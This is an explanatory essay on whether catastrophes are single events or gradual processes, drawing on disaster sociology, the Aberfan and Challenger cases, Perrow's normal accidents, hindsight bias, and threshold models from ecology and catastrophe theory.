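# Catastrophe as a Single Event or a Gradual Process

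## What counts as a catastrophe, and how it unfolds in time

In everyday English, a catastrophe is a very great loss. Most people picture one happening on a particular day, such as an earthquake, an explosion or a flood. The social scientists who began defining disaster in the 1950s pictured it much the same way, and insurers often still do. But some very large losses build up over years, and writers in several fields disagree about whether to call them catastrophes.

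On 26 December 2004, an earthquake under the sea off Sumatra caused a tsunami that struck coasts around the Indian Ocean within hours. It was clearly a catastrophe, and a sudden one. The American judge Richard Posner (2008) begins *Public policy towards catastrophe* with it as the model of a disaster with a very low or unknown probability and enormous losses.

By contrast, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes antibiotic resistance as a trend of many years with several sources. Struggling health systems in poor countries use antibiotics as a cure-all, doctors in rich countries prescribe them improperly, and the bacteria mutate. People notice scattered signs, such as a superbug in one hospital and then in another. Patients die of infections that doctors could once cure, but nobody can name the date this began, and reporters would struggle to cover it as daily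 news.

People readily call only the tsunami a catastrophe. Size alone can't explain this, since a loss spread over thirty years and thousands of hospitals can be as large as one that happens in a morning. But the tsunami has a date, a coastline and a single cause that everyone can point to, and some of the best-known definitions require these features.

### Hazard, disaster, catastrophe

A hazard is a physical, biological or technical process that can do harm, such as an earthquake, a virus or a leak from a chemical tank. An earthquake under an empty desert hurts nobody, so disaster researchers use the word "disaster" only for a serious disruption of a community's life by harm it cannot absorb with its ordinary means. Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer even say in *Sociology of Disasters* that there is no such thing as a natural disaster. Wind speed and ground motion explain only part of the damage.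 The rest depends on vulnerability, the features of people, buildings or institutions that make a hazard harmful to them.

In disaster research "catastrophe" has a narrower sense than in ordinary speech. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1993), in *Disasters and Catastrophes*, argued that a catastrophe differs from a disaster in kind as well as in size, just as a disaster is more than a big accident. He gave four reasons:

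- A catastrophe hits most or all of a community. In Homestead, Florida, Hurricane Andrew damaged or destroyed the vast majority of houses, so people who lost their homes could not move in with relatives nearby, as they typically do after a disaster.
- It hits the emergency services' own buildings. After Cyclone Tracy in Darwin and the Tangshan earthquake of 1976, the organisations that would normally respond first often had no place to work from.
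- Local officials cannot do their jobs, often well into the recovery, because they are dead, injured or out of contact with the people they serve.
- Most everyday functions (work, school, water, power, telephones) stop sharply and all at once.

By this standard, the 1985 Mexico City earthquake was a disaster but not a catastrophe, because life in a number of districts went on almost normally. Quarantelli drew the distinction because catastrophes need different plans, not because he thought it important in itself. For example, a plan that relies on the local fire station to send the first crew won't work if the station has collapsed.

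Most of the points on this list do not depend on speed. A town could lose its hospital, its officials and most of its sound houses over twenty years and end up with no local capacity to respond. It would fail only the point about everyday functions, which includes the words "sharply" and "all at once". However, Quarantelli was writing mainly about relatively sudden agents, and he thought his comments applied less to famines, droughts and epidemics. Peek and colleagues treat these categories as ideal types that no real case has to match in every feature. They class the COVID-19 pandemic as a catastrophe even though it did almost no damage to buildings.

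Outside disaster research, the word "catastrophe" is used more loosely and often refers to harm on a larger scale. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being worldwide. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another loss of nearly all of humanity's long-term potential, and philosophers disagree about whether it has to be a single event.

### The words that carry the time condition

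The word "catastrophe" has long been associated with a single moment. It comes from a Greek verb meaning "to overturn", and in the 1500s English speakers used it for the final event of a play, especially a tragedy. By the mid-eighteenth century, according to Restoration & Remediation's *Catastrophe (CAT) Remediation and Restoration Considerations*, they were applying it to earthquakes and volcanic eruptions.

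Later researchers have relied most on the sociologist Charles Fritz's 1961 definition of disaster. Fritz had overseen field studies, mostly of plane crashes, for a research centre at the University of Chicago. His definition, which Eric Holdeman quotes in full, describes a disaster as an event, "concentrated in time and space", in which a society or a fairly self-sufficient part of one faces severe danger. The losses of people and property must be great enough to disrupt the social structure and prevent the society from carrying out some or all of its essential functions.

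The words "event" and "concentrated in time" set the definition's time condition, and a slow loss could meet all the others. A drought that empties a farming region over ten years brings severe danger, kills people, ruins property and ends the region's essential functions. It falls outside the definition only because it is not concentrated in time.

That clause fits what the early researchers went out to look at. As Peek and colleagues recount, the American military paid for the first field teams because it wanted to know how civilians would behave under extreme stress, and tornadoes, fires and train derailments served as natural experiments. Later researchers have gone different ways. Peek and colleagues keep most of Fritz's content but say that a disaster need not be concentrated in time and space. The encyclopedia article *Disaster Research*, by contrast, reports considerable agreement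 that disasters are "relatively sudden occasions". (The quarrel over whether slow harms belong in the field at all is a long one.)

Posner's definition, from his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, is stricter. He defines a catastrophe as an event that people believe to be very improbable and that, if it occurs, does harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. The words "event", "sudden" and "discontinuous" all express the time condition. Fritz requires the disaster itself to fit into a short stretch of time, and Posner adds that it must contrast with what came before. A river that floods part of a town every spring does concentrated damage each time, but by the fifth spring the damage is no longer discontinuous with earlier events. Because the harm only has to *seem* discontinuous, people may disagree about whether an event is a catastrophe.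 An engineer who has warned for years about a weak levee will not see its failure as a break with the past, even though the families living behind it do.

Posner took the requirement of suddenness seriously. Resources for the Future's announcement of a seminar he gave, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), lists "abrupt, as distinct from gradual, global warming" among the neglected catastrophes. Whether global warming falls within his subject therefore depends on its pace. He was less strict about improbability. In the 2008 chapter, he called the 2005 flooding of New Orleans comparable to the tsunami, although the Army's Corps of Engineers had put the flood's probability at 0.33% a year, or almost 10% over thirty years.

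### Events and processes

Philosophers distinguish events from processes. An event, such as a flood, has a beginning and an end, so people can date it and count it. A process, such as erosion, is change that goes on over time and may have no clear start or finish. People measure processes instead of counting them, so they ask how much a coast has eroded or how fast it is eroding, but not how many erosions it has had.

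Events and processes also differ in whether they must reach an end point to have happened. Aristotle observed that someone who is building a house has not yet built it, whereas someone who sees a house has already seen it. The same distinction applies to harm. If engineers shore up a collapsing dam in time, the dam never collapsed. But a coast has eroded even if engineers halt the erosion, because it has already lost some metres of land. Intervention can therefore prevent all the harm from a collapse, but only the further harm from a gradual process.

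The same stretch of history can often be described correctly as either an event or a process. The First World War is counted as one event, with a start and end date, but the fighting spread and stalled over years, and a soldier in 1916 had no idea how much of it remained. A historian may list an epidemic as one outbreak, while doctors working through it see transmission speed up and slow down. Researchers have described COVID-19 both ways. Peek and colleagues list it among the "landmark events" of this century, alongside the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2004 tsunami. Boin and colleagues class it as a slow-burning crisis and stress how it crept up on one country after another in full view.

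Seabrooke and Tsingou, in *Europe's fast- and slow-burning crises*, treat fast and slow as ways in which people understand a crisis. People who see a crisis as fast-burning rally money and ideas for intense political action, while those who see it as slow-burning worry about how the issue is framed and how society's expectations are shifting. Some events, such as a tsunami, can't plausibly be described as slow. But when a large event consists of many small ones, as a war or an epidemic does, people have real freedom in how they describe it, and the description affects what they do.

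### Build-up, trigger and loss

Calling a catastrophe gradual is not very informative unless one specifies whether the build-up, the trigger or the loss was gradual. The build-up is the period in which the conditions for a loss accumulate. The trigger, if there is one, is the occurrence that turns those conditions into loss. The loss is the harm itself. Each can be fast or slow, more or less independently of the others.

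Before an earthquake, strain builds along a fault for centuries and people put up weak buildings for decades. Then the ground shakes, often for less than a minute, and the buildings collapse. Everyone calls this sudden, although nearly everything that led to it was slow. At Chernobyl, the trigger took moments, but the contamination caused harm for years. A famine can have a slow trigger, such as a drought that lasts for seasons while people use up their stored grain. A leaking waste dump may have no trigger at all, and people fall ill at different times as chemicals spread through the soil.

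Antibiotic resistance resembles the dump. It builds up slowly, the losses are scattered, and no single occurrence turns the build-up into the losses. But a patient with an infection that no drug can treat experiences it as an event that lasts about a week.

Many disagreements about whether a catastrophe was gradual come from not separating its parts. Two people can agree on every fact about the flooding of New Orleans and still disagree about whether it was gradual, because one is thinking of the years when the flood risk was known and the other of the night the water came in.

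Crisis researchers use a coarser scheme. Paul 't Hart and Arjen Boin sorted crises by how fast they begin and how fast they end, which gives four types. Boin and colleagues reproduce the scheme, and a case for each type makes it easier to read:

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning: the Cuban Missile Crisis | Long-shadow: the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
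| **Slow onset** | Cathartic: the Year 2000 computer problem | Slow-burning, or creeping: climate change |

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the textbook case of a crisis that starts suddenly, ends and passes into history. The Year 2000 problem fits the cathartic type, which builds slowly and ends quickly. For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, and worry about what computers would do in January 2000 grew through the 1990s. Little failed when the date came, and the matter was closed within weeks. Climate change has neither a clear beginning nor an end in sight, and it appears in scattered episodes such as forest fires and submerged islands. It is a standard example of a creeping crisis, a threat that develops over a long time, gives early signs, and receives uneven attention and too little response.

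Whether 11 September was a fast-burning crisis is open to dispute. Boin and colleagues suggest that it has probably replaced Cuba as the standard example, at least for American political scientists. But in *Governing after crisis*, Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008) describe how the attacks led to an overhaul of American intelligence and changed security policy across most of the western world, with effects that were still continuing as they wrote. Although the attacks took one morning, whether the crisis ended quickly depends on what counts as closure. The book gives several reasons why closure is slow: journalists keep investigating, official inquiries lead to further inquiries, and victims go to court.

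The scheme also has only one entry for onset, so it cannot separate a slow build-up from a fast trigger in a case like New Orleans, which had both. The division into build-up, trigger and loss is more useful for explaining how catastrophes develop, while the onset and closure table is better suited to describing how governments experience them.

### What depends on the definition

Deaths can go uncounted when a disaster unfolds slowly. In his foreword to Perry and Quarantelli's *What Is a Disaster?* (2005), Joseph Scanlon points to a heat wave in Chicago that killed more people than the Northridge earthquake, Hurricane Andrew or the Oklahoma City bombing. Journalists in the city's newsrooms still debated whether it was truly a disaster. Politicians and communities came to accept heat waves as disasters after one killed 10,000 people in France in 2003, though heat waves have always killed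 people. Deaths can also go uncounted because of secrecy. The same foreword recalls the famine of 1958 to 1961 in China, in which about 30 million people died while the government kept it secret. EM-DAT, the international disaster database, describes a disaster as unforeseen and often sudden. Because it says "often", slow events such as droughts can qualify. Antibiotic resistance fits the description badly because doctors have long foreseen it.

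Forecasting also differs between events and processes. For an event, a forecaster estimates the probability per year and the likely size separately. Zeckhauser (1995), in *Insurance and Catastrophes*, compares the bombings of the World Trade Center in New York and the federal building in Oklahoma City, which involved the same type of bomb but very different death tolls. He suggests that an insurer may learn a lot from such attacks about how likely the next one is, and much less about how many people it will kill. Neither estimate suits a process that has already started, such as antibiotic resistance. There, a forecaster can more usefully estimate how far resistance has spread, how fast it is spreading and which drugs will fail next.

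Insurers use "catastrophe" to mean a sudden and often violent event with more than $25 million of property damage, according to Restoration & Remediation. Zeckhauser thought that this "bolt from the blue" picture missed many of the losses that hurt insurers most. His main example is American liability law. Between 1975 and 1989 the number of product liability cases in the federal courts rose almost sixfold, and by the late 1980s asbestos accounted for 60% of them. These claims over old products followed a change in what courts would award, not an explosion or storm. Zeckhauser's own definition still includes suddenness, but only in the discovery of a loss that may have taken decades. He says an aggregate catastrophe occurs when many people who share a risk "suddenly find that they have suffered a loss".

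The philosophers' point about countability also matters in insurance. Many policies set their limits and deductibles per "occurrence", so the number of occurrences can change what an insurer owes. Murray, in *The Law of Describing Accidents*, found that most courts count occurrences by looking for causes and reach inconsistent results on very similar facts. He proposes that they test for statistical independence instead, meaning, roughly, that they check whether one loss changes the odds of another.

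The division of labour inside governments also weakens prevention, though less visibly. Encompass' *The twilight zone between crisis and risk management* contrasts two kinds of work. Risk managers deal with threats that they can define and whose chances they know, and they face no urgency because nothing has happened yet. Crisis managers deal with high uncertainty and high urgency together. Neither group is well placed to handle a slow threat, because its course is too uncertain for the risk managers and on any given day it is not urgent enough for the crisis managers. Unlike the tsunami, a slow threat offers what Boin and colleagues call time to act, but they add that this makes no difference if the authorities fail to realise that the time is running out.

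## Causes that build up before a sudden disaster

Many sudden disasters, like slow threats, give people time to act in the years before they happen. The British sociologist Barry Turner developed a theory of this in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after reading the official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an eleven-year period. He found that the causes of the large ones had been accumulating for years, and he called this build-up the incubation period. A later article, *Drifting into failure* (2014), describes it as a time of gradually rising risk that people mostly fail to recognise.

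Turner thought large failures need time for much the same reason large achievements do. The blog post *It takes hard work to create chaos!* (2022) quotes his remark that small failures can happen very quickly but large ones "can only be produced if time and resources are devoted to them". A driver can wreck a car in a second, but burying a school under coal waste takes a colliery, a workforce and years of tipping. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, he called such an outcome an "anti-task". If someone near the top of an organisation makes a mistake, everyone below may carry it out as efficiently as they would a good plan.

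### Turner's stages at Aberfan

One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan, a mining village in South Wales. On 21 October 1966 a heap of colliery waste, Tip No. 7, slid down the mountain onto the junior school and nearby houses. Johnes recounts in *The Political Aftermath of the Aberfan Disaster* that it killed 144 people, 116 of them schoolchildren.

Turner's six-stage sequence starts from a notionally normal situation, in which people share beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. In the South Wales coalfield, mines had long tipped their waste on the mountainsides. When the House of Commons debated the disaster a year later, the local MP, S. O. Davies, recalled that as a young miner he had asked a colliery manager why the waste wasn't packed back underground. The manager told him it was cheaper to haul it up the shaft and tip it. By the 1960s, according to Hansard (1967),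 the record of that debate, the region had thousands of tips. The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, had no tipping policy, and no law dealt with the safety of tips.

During the incubation period, people overlook or misread events that don't fit accepted beliefs. *Aberfan* (Petley, 2016) reviews the earlier slides that the official Tribunal of Inquiry described. In December 1939, about 180,000 tons of waste slid at Cilfynydd, five miles from Aberfan, crossed a main road and blocked the river. Nobody died, although the road was usually busy. An engineer then wrote a memorandum on why tips slide, and a copy went to a man who later became a senior engineer at the Coal Board. It lay in a drawer until 1965. The Tribunal thought there would probably have been no disaster if people had followed the memorandum's advice.

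In 1944 another tip at Aberfan slid about 500 metres and left a scar that was still visible in 1966. Tip No. 7 itself failed in 1963, probably more than once. A union official who inspected it said it was as if somebody had scooped out the middle with a huge shovel. In the six months before the disaster, two witnesses used a dead tree as a marker and judged that the foot of the tip had moved 20 to 30 feet downhill.

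The local council had been complaining since 1959. In 1963 its deputy engineer sent several letters headed "Danger from coal slurry being tipped at the rear of the Pantglas Schools". In 1964 a councillor, Mrs Williams, warned the planning committee that the tip could threaten the whole school if it moved. The Coal Board replied that it was using experts, and it continued tipping.

Turner looked for reasons people miss such signs, and Aberfan illustrates most of them. He found that organisations hold rigid beliefs and disregard complaints from outsiders. Alderman Tudor, who had raised the matter with the Board's staff, told the Tribunal that as a layman he could not argue with a man who knew so much more about mining. Turner added that powerful organisations can decide which hazards they recognise.

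A smaller problem can also draw attention away from a larger one, as the slurry may have done. The council's letters were about wet waste running off the tip, and the parties still disagreed at the Tribunal about whether the tip itself had slipped in 1963. The Board's own expert witness did not accept until the 66th day that an aerial photograph settled the question. Information also goes astray in large organisations, as the 1939 memorandum did, rules fall out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. The MP David Gibson-Watt wondered in the debate whether the Board's staff had thought like people who live below a volcano.

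The next stage is the precipitating event, Turner's term for the trigger, and the onset of the disaster follows immediately. At Aberfan the two are hard to separate, because the waste reached the school so soon after it began to move. Turner thought the last error matters relatively little once enough others have accumulated. If Tip No. 7 had held that Friday, it might well have collapsed in another wet spell.

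At the Tribunal, the Coal Board's counsel at first blamed a coincidence of geological factors, none exceptional in itself. Turner thought chance events were very unlikely to produce a large disaster on their own. The Board's explanation failed on day 65, when its own expert said that the mountain's only exceptional feature was its use as a tipping site. The Board's chairman, Lord Robens, had also spoken of unknown springs beneath the tip, but Johnes points out that the springs were on maps of the area and that village schoolboys had played in them.

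Rescue and salvage follow the onset, as people improvise and hastily revise their understanding of the danger. At Aberfan, rescuers brought nobody out alive after the first two hours. In the last stage, full cultural readjustment, an inquiry explains the failure and people change their beliefs and rules. The Tribunal recommended treating every tip as potentially dangerous and as an engineering structure. The Board then gathered comprehensive information about all its tips for the first time, according to Glamorgan Archives' *The Aberfan Tribunal*, and Parliament passed a law on tips in 1969. Yet Times Higher Education notes that nobody was prosecuted, dismissed or even demoted, and that the villagers continued to live below two 100-foot tips.

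### How warnings come to look normal

Many of the people who raised the alarm at Aberfan were outsiders, but the people who knew most about the fault in the space shuttle Challenger were the engineers and managers responsible for it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. The cause was a failure of the O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Managers at the company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

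The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records in the National Archives and found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan, who had expected to find misconduct, called what had gone wrong the normalization of deviance, meaning that people in an organisation gradually come to treat departures from their own standards as normal.

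Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes a repeated cycle at NASA. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as a damaged seal, and formally acknowledged that it might be serious. They then reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk and launched again. Each review used the outcome of the previous one as its standard, so over several years NASA came to accept far more damage than it would have at the start, without anyone deciding to lower the standard.

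Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warnings about the shuttle did not look alarming when they arrived. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later, damage became so common that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted.

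The shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, and each safe return strengthened the belief that the seals were no threat. But 24 safe flights were weak evidence for that belief. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would have been about 38% (0.96^24).

NASA's reviews did not correct the mistake either. Before every launch, project teams presented their risk assessments to a formal four-tier review. The people at the top relied on those teams' engineering analysis, so each tier built on a judgement made by the tier below. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Nobody hid the damage, and everyone at the agency knew about it, but the people in charge of oversight could not see how serious it was.

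Seventeen years later, foam insulation fell from the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit its wing. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing another crew of seven. Foam had come off on earlier flights. A few days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and discounted it as a probable cause.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow put less weight on people's beliefs and more on the system's design. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two or more small failures in a complex system can interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot understand. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that each step follows the last with no slack, operators cannot intervene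 before serious damage occurs. Perrow believed that such systems will have some accidents however well people run them, although he accepted that most accidents come from one major failure that someone could have prevented. In his account, the danger is present from the day the plant opens, whereas in Turner's, errors build up over time. Turner and his colleague Nick Pidgeon objected that the concepts of complexity and coupling are hard to apply in practice and probably overlap.

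### From organisations to societies

*At Risk*, a textbook by Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, uses the Pressure and Release model to explain why an earthquake kills many people. The model traces their vulnerability back through a chain of causes. The most immediate causes are unsafe conditions, such as weak houses on a steep slope. These come from dynamic pressures, such as the rapid growth of a city that has no building inspectors. The dynamic pressures come from root causes, such as who owns land and who has political power. In the model, the hazard presses on people from one side and their vulnerability from the other. Nobody can stop an earthquake, so the pressure can be relieved only by making people less vulnerable.

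Two earthquakes in 2010 seem to support the model. The one in Haiti on 12 January had a magnitude of 7.0. The one in Chile on 27 February had a magnitude of 8.8 and released roughly 500 times as much energy. About 525 people died in Chile, including those killed by the tsunami. Haiti's toll is disputed. The government put it at about 316,000, while a 2011 report for the American aid agency USAID estimated between 46,000 and 85,000. Even the lowest estimate is more than 80 times the toll in Chile.

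Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades, after a long history of large earthquakes. In Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital, migrants from the poor countryside lived in heavy concrete houses with little steel reinforcement, and hardly anyone inspected the buildings. Generations of poverty and bad government had led to these conditions.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of vulnerability. The Haitian earthquake was shallow and close to a crowded capital, whereas the Chilean one began offshore. Magnitude measures the energy released at the source, not how hard the ground shakes under a given house, so part of the difference in deaths comes from the hazard, though probably not all of it. The model also lists causes without showing how much each one contributes. Many countries have been poor and badly governed for generations, and most did not lose tens of thousands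 of people in a disaster in 2010.

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in a London apartment block on 14 June 2017. DW's *UK* (2024) notes that it started as a small fridge fire on the fourth storey. In its final report, published in September 2024, the official inquiry blamed "decades of failure" by government and construction industry bodies, and the "systematic dishonesty" of firms that made building materials, according to Fortune's *London’s Grenfell inferno was ‘culmination of decades of failure’* (2024). In one of these failures, officials did not publish the results of a 2001 government fire test in which cladding panels of the type later used on the tower burned violently.

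The Grenfell Tower fire started in a fridge. A fridge fire normally damages one kitchen, and the 72 deaths can't be explained without the combustible cladding that builders had put on the outside walls. The inquiry's chair, Martin Moore-Bick, said that all the deaths were avoidable and that those responsible for the building's safety had failed the residents over a number of years.

### Hindsight and the cases that did not fail

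Most of these researchers began with a disaster and worked backwards, which is a problem for their theories. Perrow himself pointed this out in 1994, when he called accident investigations "left censored" because they examine only systems that failed, not similar ones that didn't. Even if investigators find warnings before every disaster, most warnings may not lead to one.

Suppose a coalfield has 1,000 tips, 100 of them have slipped a little, and one of those 100 later buries part of a village. The inquiry will find that the earlier slip was a clear warning, even though the other 99 tips also slipped and killed nobody. A manager who saw a tip slipping beforehand faced a 1% chance of disaster, but afterwards he will seem to have ignored a near certainty.

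The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in the 1970s that people who know how something turned out tend to think that outcome was more likely all along. Any large organisation has overdue repairs and unanswered letters on an ordinary day. After a disaster, an investigator can pick out those that seem relevant and join them into a chain. Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly using knowledge they did not have. He also observed that an inquiry turns a messy problem into a well-structured one. That helps people learn from it, but it can also make the danger seem to have been obvious.

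This objection weakens the account of Challenger more than the account of Aberfan. At Aberfan, an engineer named the danger and the school in writing three years before the slide, which is clearly a warning even without hindsight. The evidence on the O-rings was harder to interpret, and even the engineers who opposed the launch did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

Cases that did not end in disaster supply some of the missing comparison. After Aberfan, the Coal Board and local authorities inspected tips across England and Wales and found several that might be unstable. Similar faults therefore existed elsewhere without any deaths, and the critics are right that they are a poor guide to where the next disaster will happen. But the inspectors had also found faults to repair, and work began at once. A warning can justify action even when disaster is unlikely. For example, a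 1% chance of burying a school is a good reason to stop tipping above it.

Researchers can also study how people respond to near misses without waiting for a disaster. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to assess the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. People judged the manager in the near miss much more like the successful manager than like the one who failed. This fits what Vaughan found at NASA, and hindsight about a real accident cannot explain it.

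Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that staff in these organisations take small faults very seriously. In one well-known story from this work, a sailor on an American carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor for reporting the loss.

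Stories like this suggest that people can catch faults while they are still accumulating, but they do not prove that catching them prevents disasters. Researchers chose these organisations because they had succeeded, just as Turner chose his because they had failed. Other organisations may have been equally careful and still had accidents.

A better comparison is between NASA's own decisions. It always halted flights to correct problems that were a clear threat to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but under the same schedule pressure it kept flying when the danger was ambiguous. Vaughan's account of ambiguous warnings explains this pattern, which recklessness would not. Her account and Turner's are therefore fairly convincing about why people miss warnings, but they are much less useful for predicting which of the many organisations with similar faults will have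 a disaster.

### Old causes and a datable disaster

What people blame for a disaster affects what they try to fix. The presidential commission on Challenger mainly blamed individual managers. NASA transferred some of them, and the others retired early. The commission also told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority over all safety work. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and at each centre the programmes still funded the safety staff who were supposed to check them. The commission said little about the budget decisions in Washington that had helped create the pressure to launch. Vaughan argues that this is partly why the same pattern produced the Columbia accident. She thinks a long incubation period should be an advantage, because it gives people more opportunities to intervene.

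Although Turner was interested in slow causes, the definition of disaster in his book closely follows Fritz's and keeps the requirement that a disaster be concentrated in time. On this view, the disaster at Aberfan happened on 21 October 1966, and before that day the village had a dangerous tip. If the Coal Board had removed the tip in 1965, there would have been no disaster, however long the errors had been accumulating. Turner's model is less useful for harms with no precipitating event, since its later stages all depend on one.

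## Thresholds: gradual change with an abrupt result

Every disaster Turner studied had a precipitating event. But in some systems, a slow change in conditions can cause a sudden collapse with no outside shock. Ecologists' standard example is a shallow lake. Farmers upstream use fertiliser, phosphorus washes into the water, and for years the lake stays almost as clear as before. Then, within a few seasons, algae take over, the plants on the lake bed die for lack of light, and the water turns murky. The lake stays murky even if the farmers cut their fertiliser use back to its level in the year before the algae took over.

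A threshold is a level of a slowly changing condition, such as the phosphorus in a lake, beyond which a system moves to a different state. Ecologists call this change a regime shift.

### A model with two stable states

A short equation reproduces this behaviour:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the clarity of the water, and r represents outside conditions, which are worse when r is lower. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes, so the system is at rest when the right-hand side is zero. When r = 0, this happens at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1.

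The resting points at 1 and −1 are stable. If something pushes x from 1 down to 0.9, the right-hand side becomes 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171, which is positive, so x climbs back. The resting point at 0 is unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge between two valleys. x rises to 1 if it starts at 0.1 and falls to −1 if it starts at −0.1.

Suppose the system starts at x = 1 and r falls very slowly. The upper resting point slides down a little, and the ridge rises to meet it:

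| r | Upper resting point | Downward push needed to cross the ridge | Recovery rate after a small push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The two resting points meet at x ≈ 0.58, when r ≈ −0.385, and both vanish. (Resting points satisfy r = x³ − x, and this curve turns where 3x² = 1.) If r falls any further, the only resting point left is near −1.15, and x drops to it. Until then, x had fallen by only 0.42 in total, but the last tiny worsening in conditions lowers it by another 1.73.

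Raising r back to −0.38 does not undo the drop, because the lower state is still stable there. The system climbs back only when r rises above +0.385, where the lower resting point vanishes. This property, called hysteresis, means that undoing a shift takes a larger reversal of conditions than the change that caused it. Between −0.385 and +0.385, both states are stable, and which one the system is in depends on its history.

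### Why the last push gets the blame

Suppose a storm stirs up the lake bed every few years and lowers x by 0.2. When r is 0, −0.2 or −0.3, the lake recovers each time. When r is −0.38, the same storm pushes x over the ridge and the lake turns murky for good. People who live nearby will remember the storm as the cause.

They are partly right, since the lake would have stayed clear that year without the storm. But storms of the same size had done no lasting harm before, and a further fall of about 0.005 in r would have ruined the lake even in calm weather. Hughes and colleagues (2013) similarly describe networks of slow and fast processes that wear down an ecosystem's resilience, its capacity to absorb a disturbance. The slow part resembles Turner's incubation period, except that it can happen without anyone making a mistake.

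### Catastrophe theory and its critics

In the 1970s some mathematicians hoped that models like this one would explain sudden change almost everywhere. The French mathematician René Thom set out catastrophe theory in a 1972 book, and his British colleague Christopher Zeeman popularized it. Thom used "catastrophe" for any abrupt jump between resting states, harmful or not. In *Catastrophe Theory* (1976), Zeeman explained to a general audience Thom's proof that when no more than four factors control a process, its jumps between simple resting states take only seven basic forms.

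The cusp, the form Zeeman used most, has two control factors. Adding a second factor to the equation above gives dx/dt = r + ax − x³. When a = 1, this is the same model as before. When a is negative, the fold disappears, and x declines smoothly as r falls. When a is positive, the larger it is, the further r can fall before the jump and the bigger the jump will be.

Zeeman built a machine to show this, using a cardboard disk on a pivot with two rubber bands attached near its edge. When someone slowly moves the free end of one band, the disk turns smoothly and then suddenly swings over. The theory is well supported here because the disk settles where the energy stored in the bands is lowest, and that energy can be calculated.

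Zeeman expected the most important applications of catastrophe theory to be in biology and the social sciences. In his stock market model, the two factors are the excess demand for shares and, roughly, the proportion of shares that speculators hold. A loss of demand causes a mild fall in a market of long-term investors and a crash in a market full of speculators. In his model of war, the factors are threat and cost. When both are high, the public splits into hawks and doves, and a government that follows public opinion may make one concession after another until it suddenly declares war.

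In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, Sussmann and Zahler (1978) mainly criticised the war model. They argued that such models appear to explain real behaviour but only restate that it contains jumps. Everyone already knew that countries sometimes give way repeatedly and then fight. Drawing this on a folded surface does not help predict when a country will fight, because threat and cost have no agreed units. After a war breaks out, a modeller can always stretch the axes until the war falls on the fold.

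The war model's one testable prediction is that governments are least likely to negotiate when threat and cost are both high. But in Korea, the two sides negotiated for two years from 1951 while the fighting went on. Zeeman was more careful than some of his followers, and wrote that his models described animal and human behaviour but did not yet explain it.

The mathematics survived the criticism, and it works well for a beam that buckles under a load or a liquid that boils, because physicists can write down and measure the forces. Much less survived in the social sciences. The encyclopedia entry *Catastrophe Theory* says that models of this kind must include ordinary statistical tools instead of replacing them, and that nobody has yet completed such a theory.

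Ecologists kept the fold and the hysteresis but had better ways to connect them to real systems. Boettiger and colleagues (2013) point to work by Ludwig and others, also from 1978, on a forest with its insects and birds. Those researchers used their knowledge of how the species interacted and how fast each one changed to build a model that essentially predicted that sudden shifts were possible.

### Slowing down as a warning

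Few systems are as well understood as that forest. Boettiger and colleagues note that the early researchers could predict a shift only with the right model, which meant they had already had a chance to see the shift happen. A warning sign that works without a detailed model would therefore be very useful.

The last column of the table shows that the system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as r approaches the threshold, which researchers call critical slowing down. At r = 0, a small disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time. At r = −0.38, it takes about 3.6 units, roughly ten times as long.

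Researchers can rarely disturb a whole lake and time its recovery, so they usually study its natural fluctuations. When each small shock takes longer to fade, successive measurements become more alike. The effects of separate shocks also overlap, so the fluctuations grow larger. In the model, the variance of small random fluctuations is about ten times as large at r = −0.38 as at r = 0.

Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues tested this on a lake in Michigan. Over three years they gradually added predatory fish to destabilise its food web, and watched a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the lake with the added fish more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The experiment shows that the method can work when researchers know which change to expect, measure often and have a similar lake to compare.

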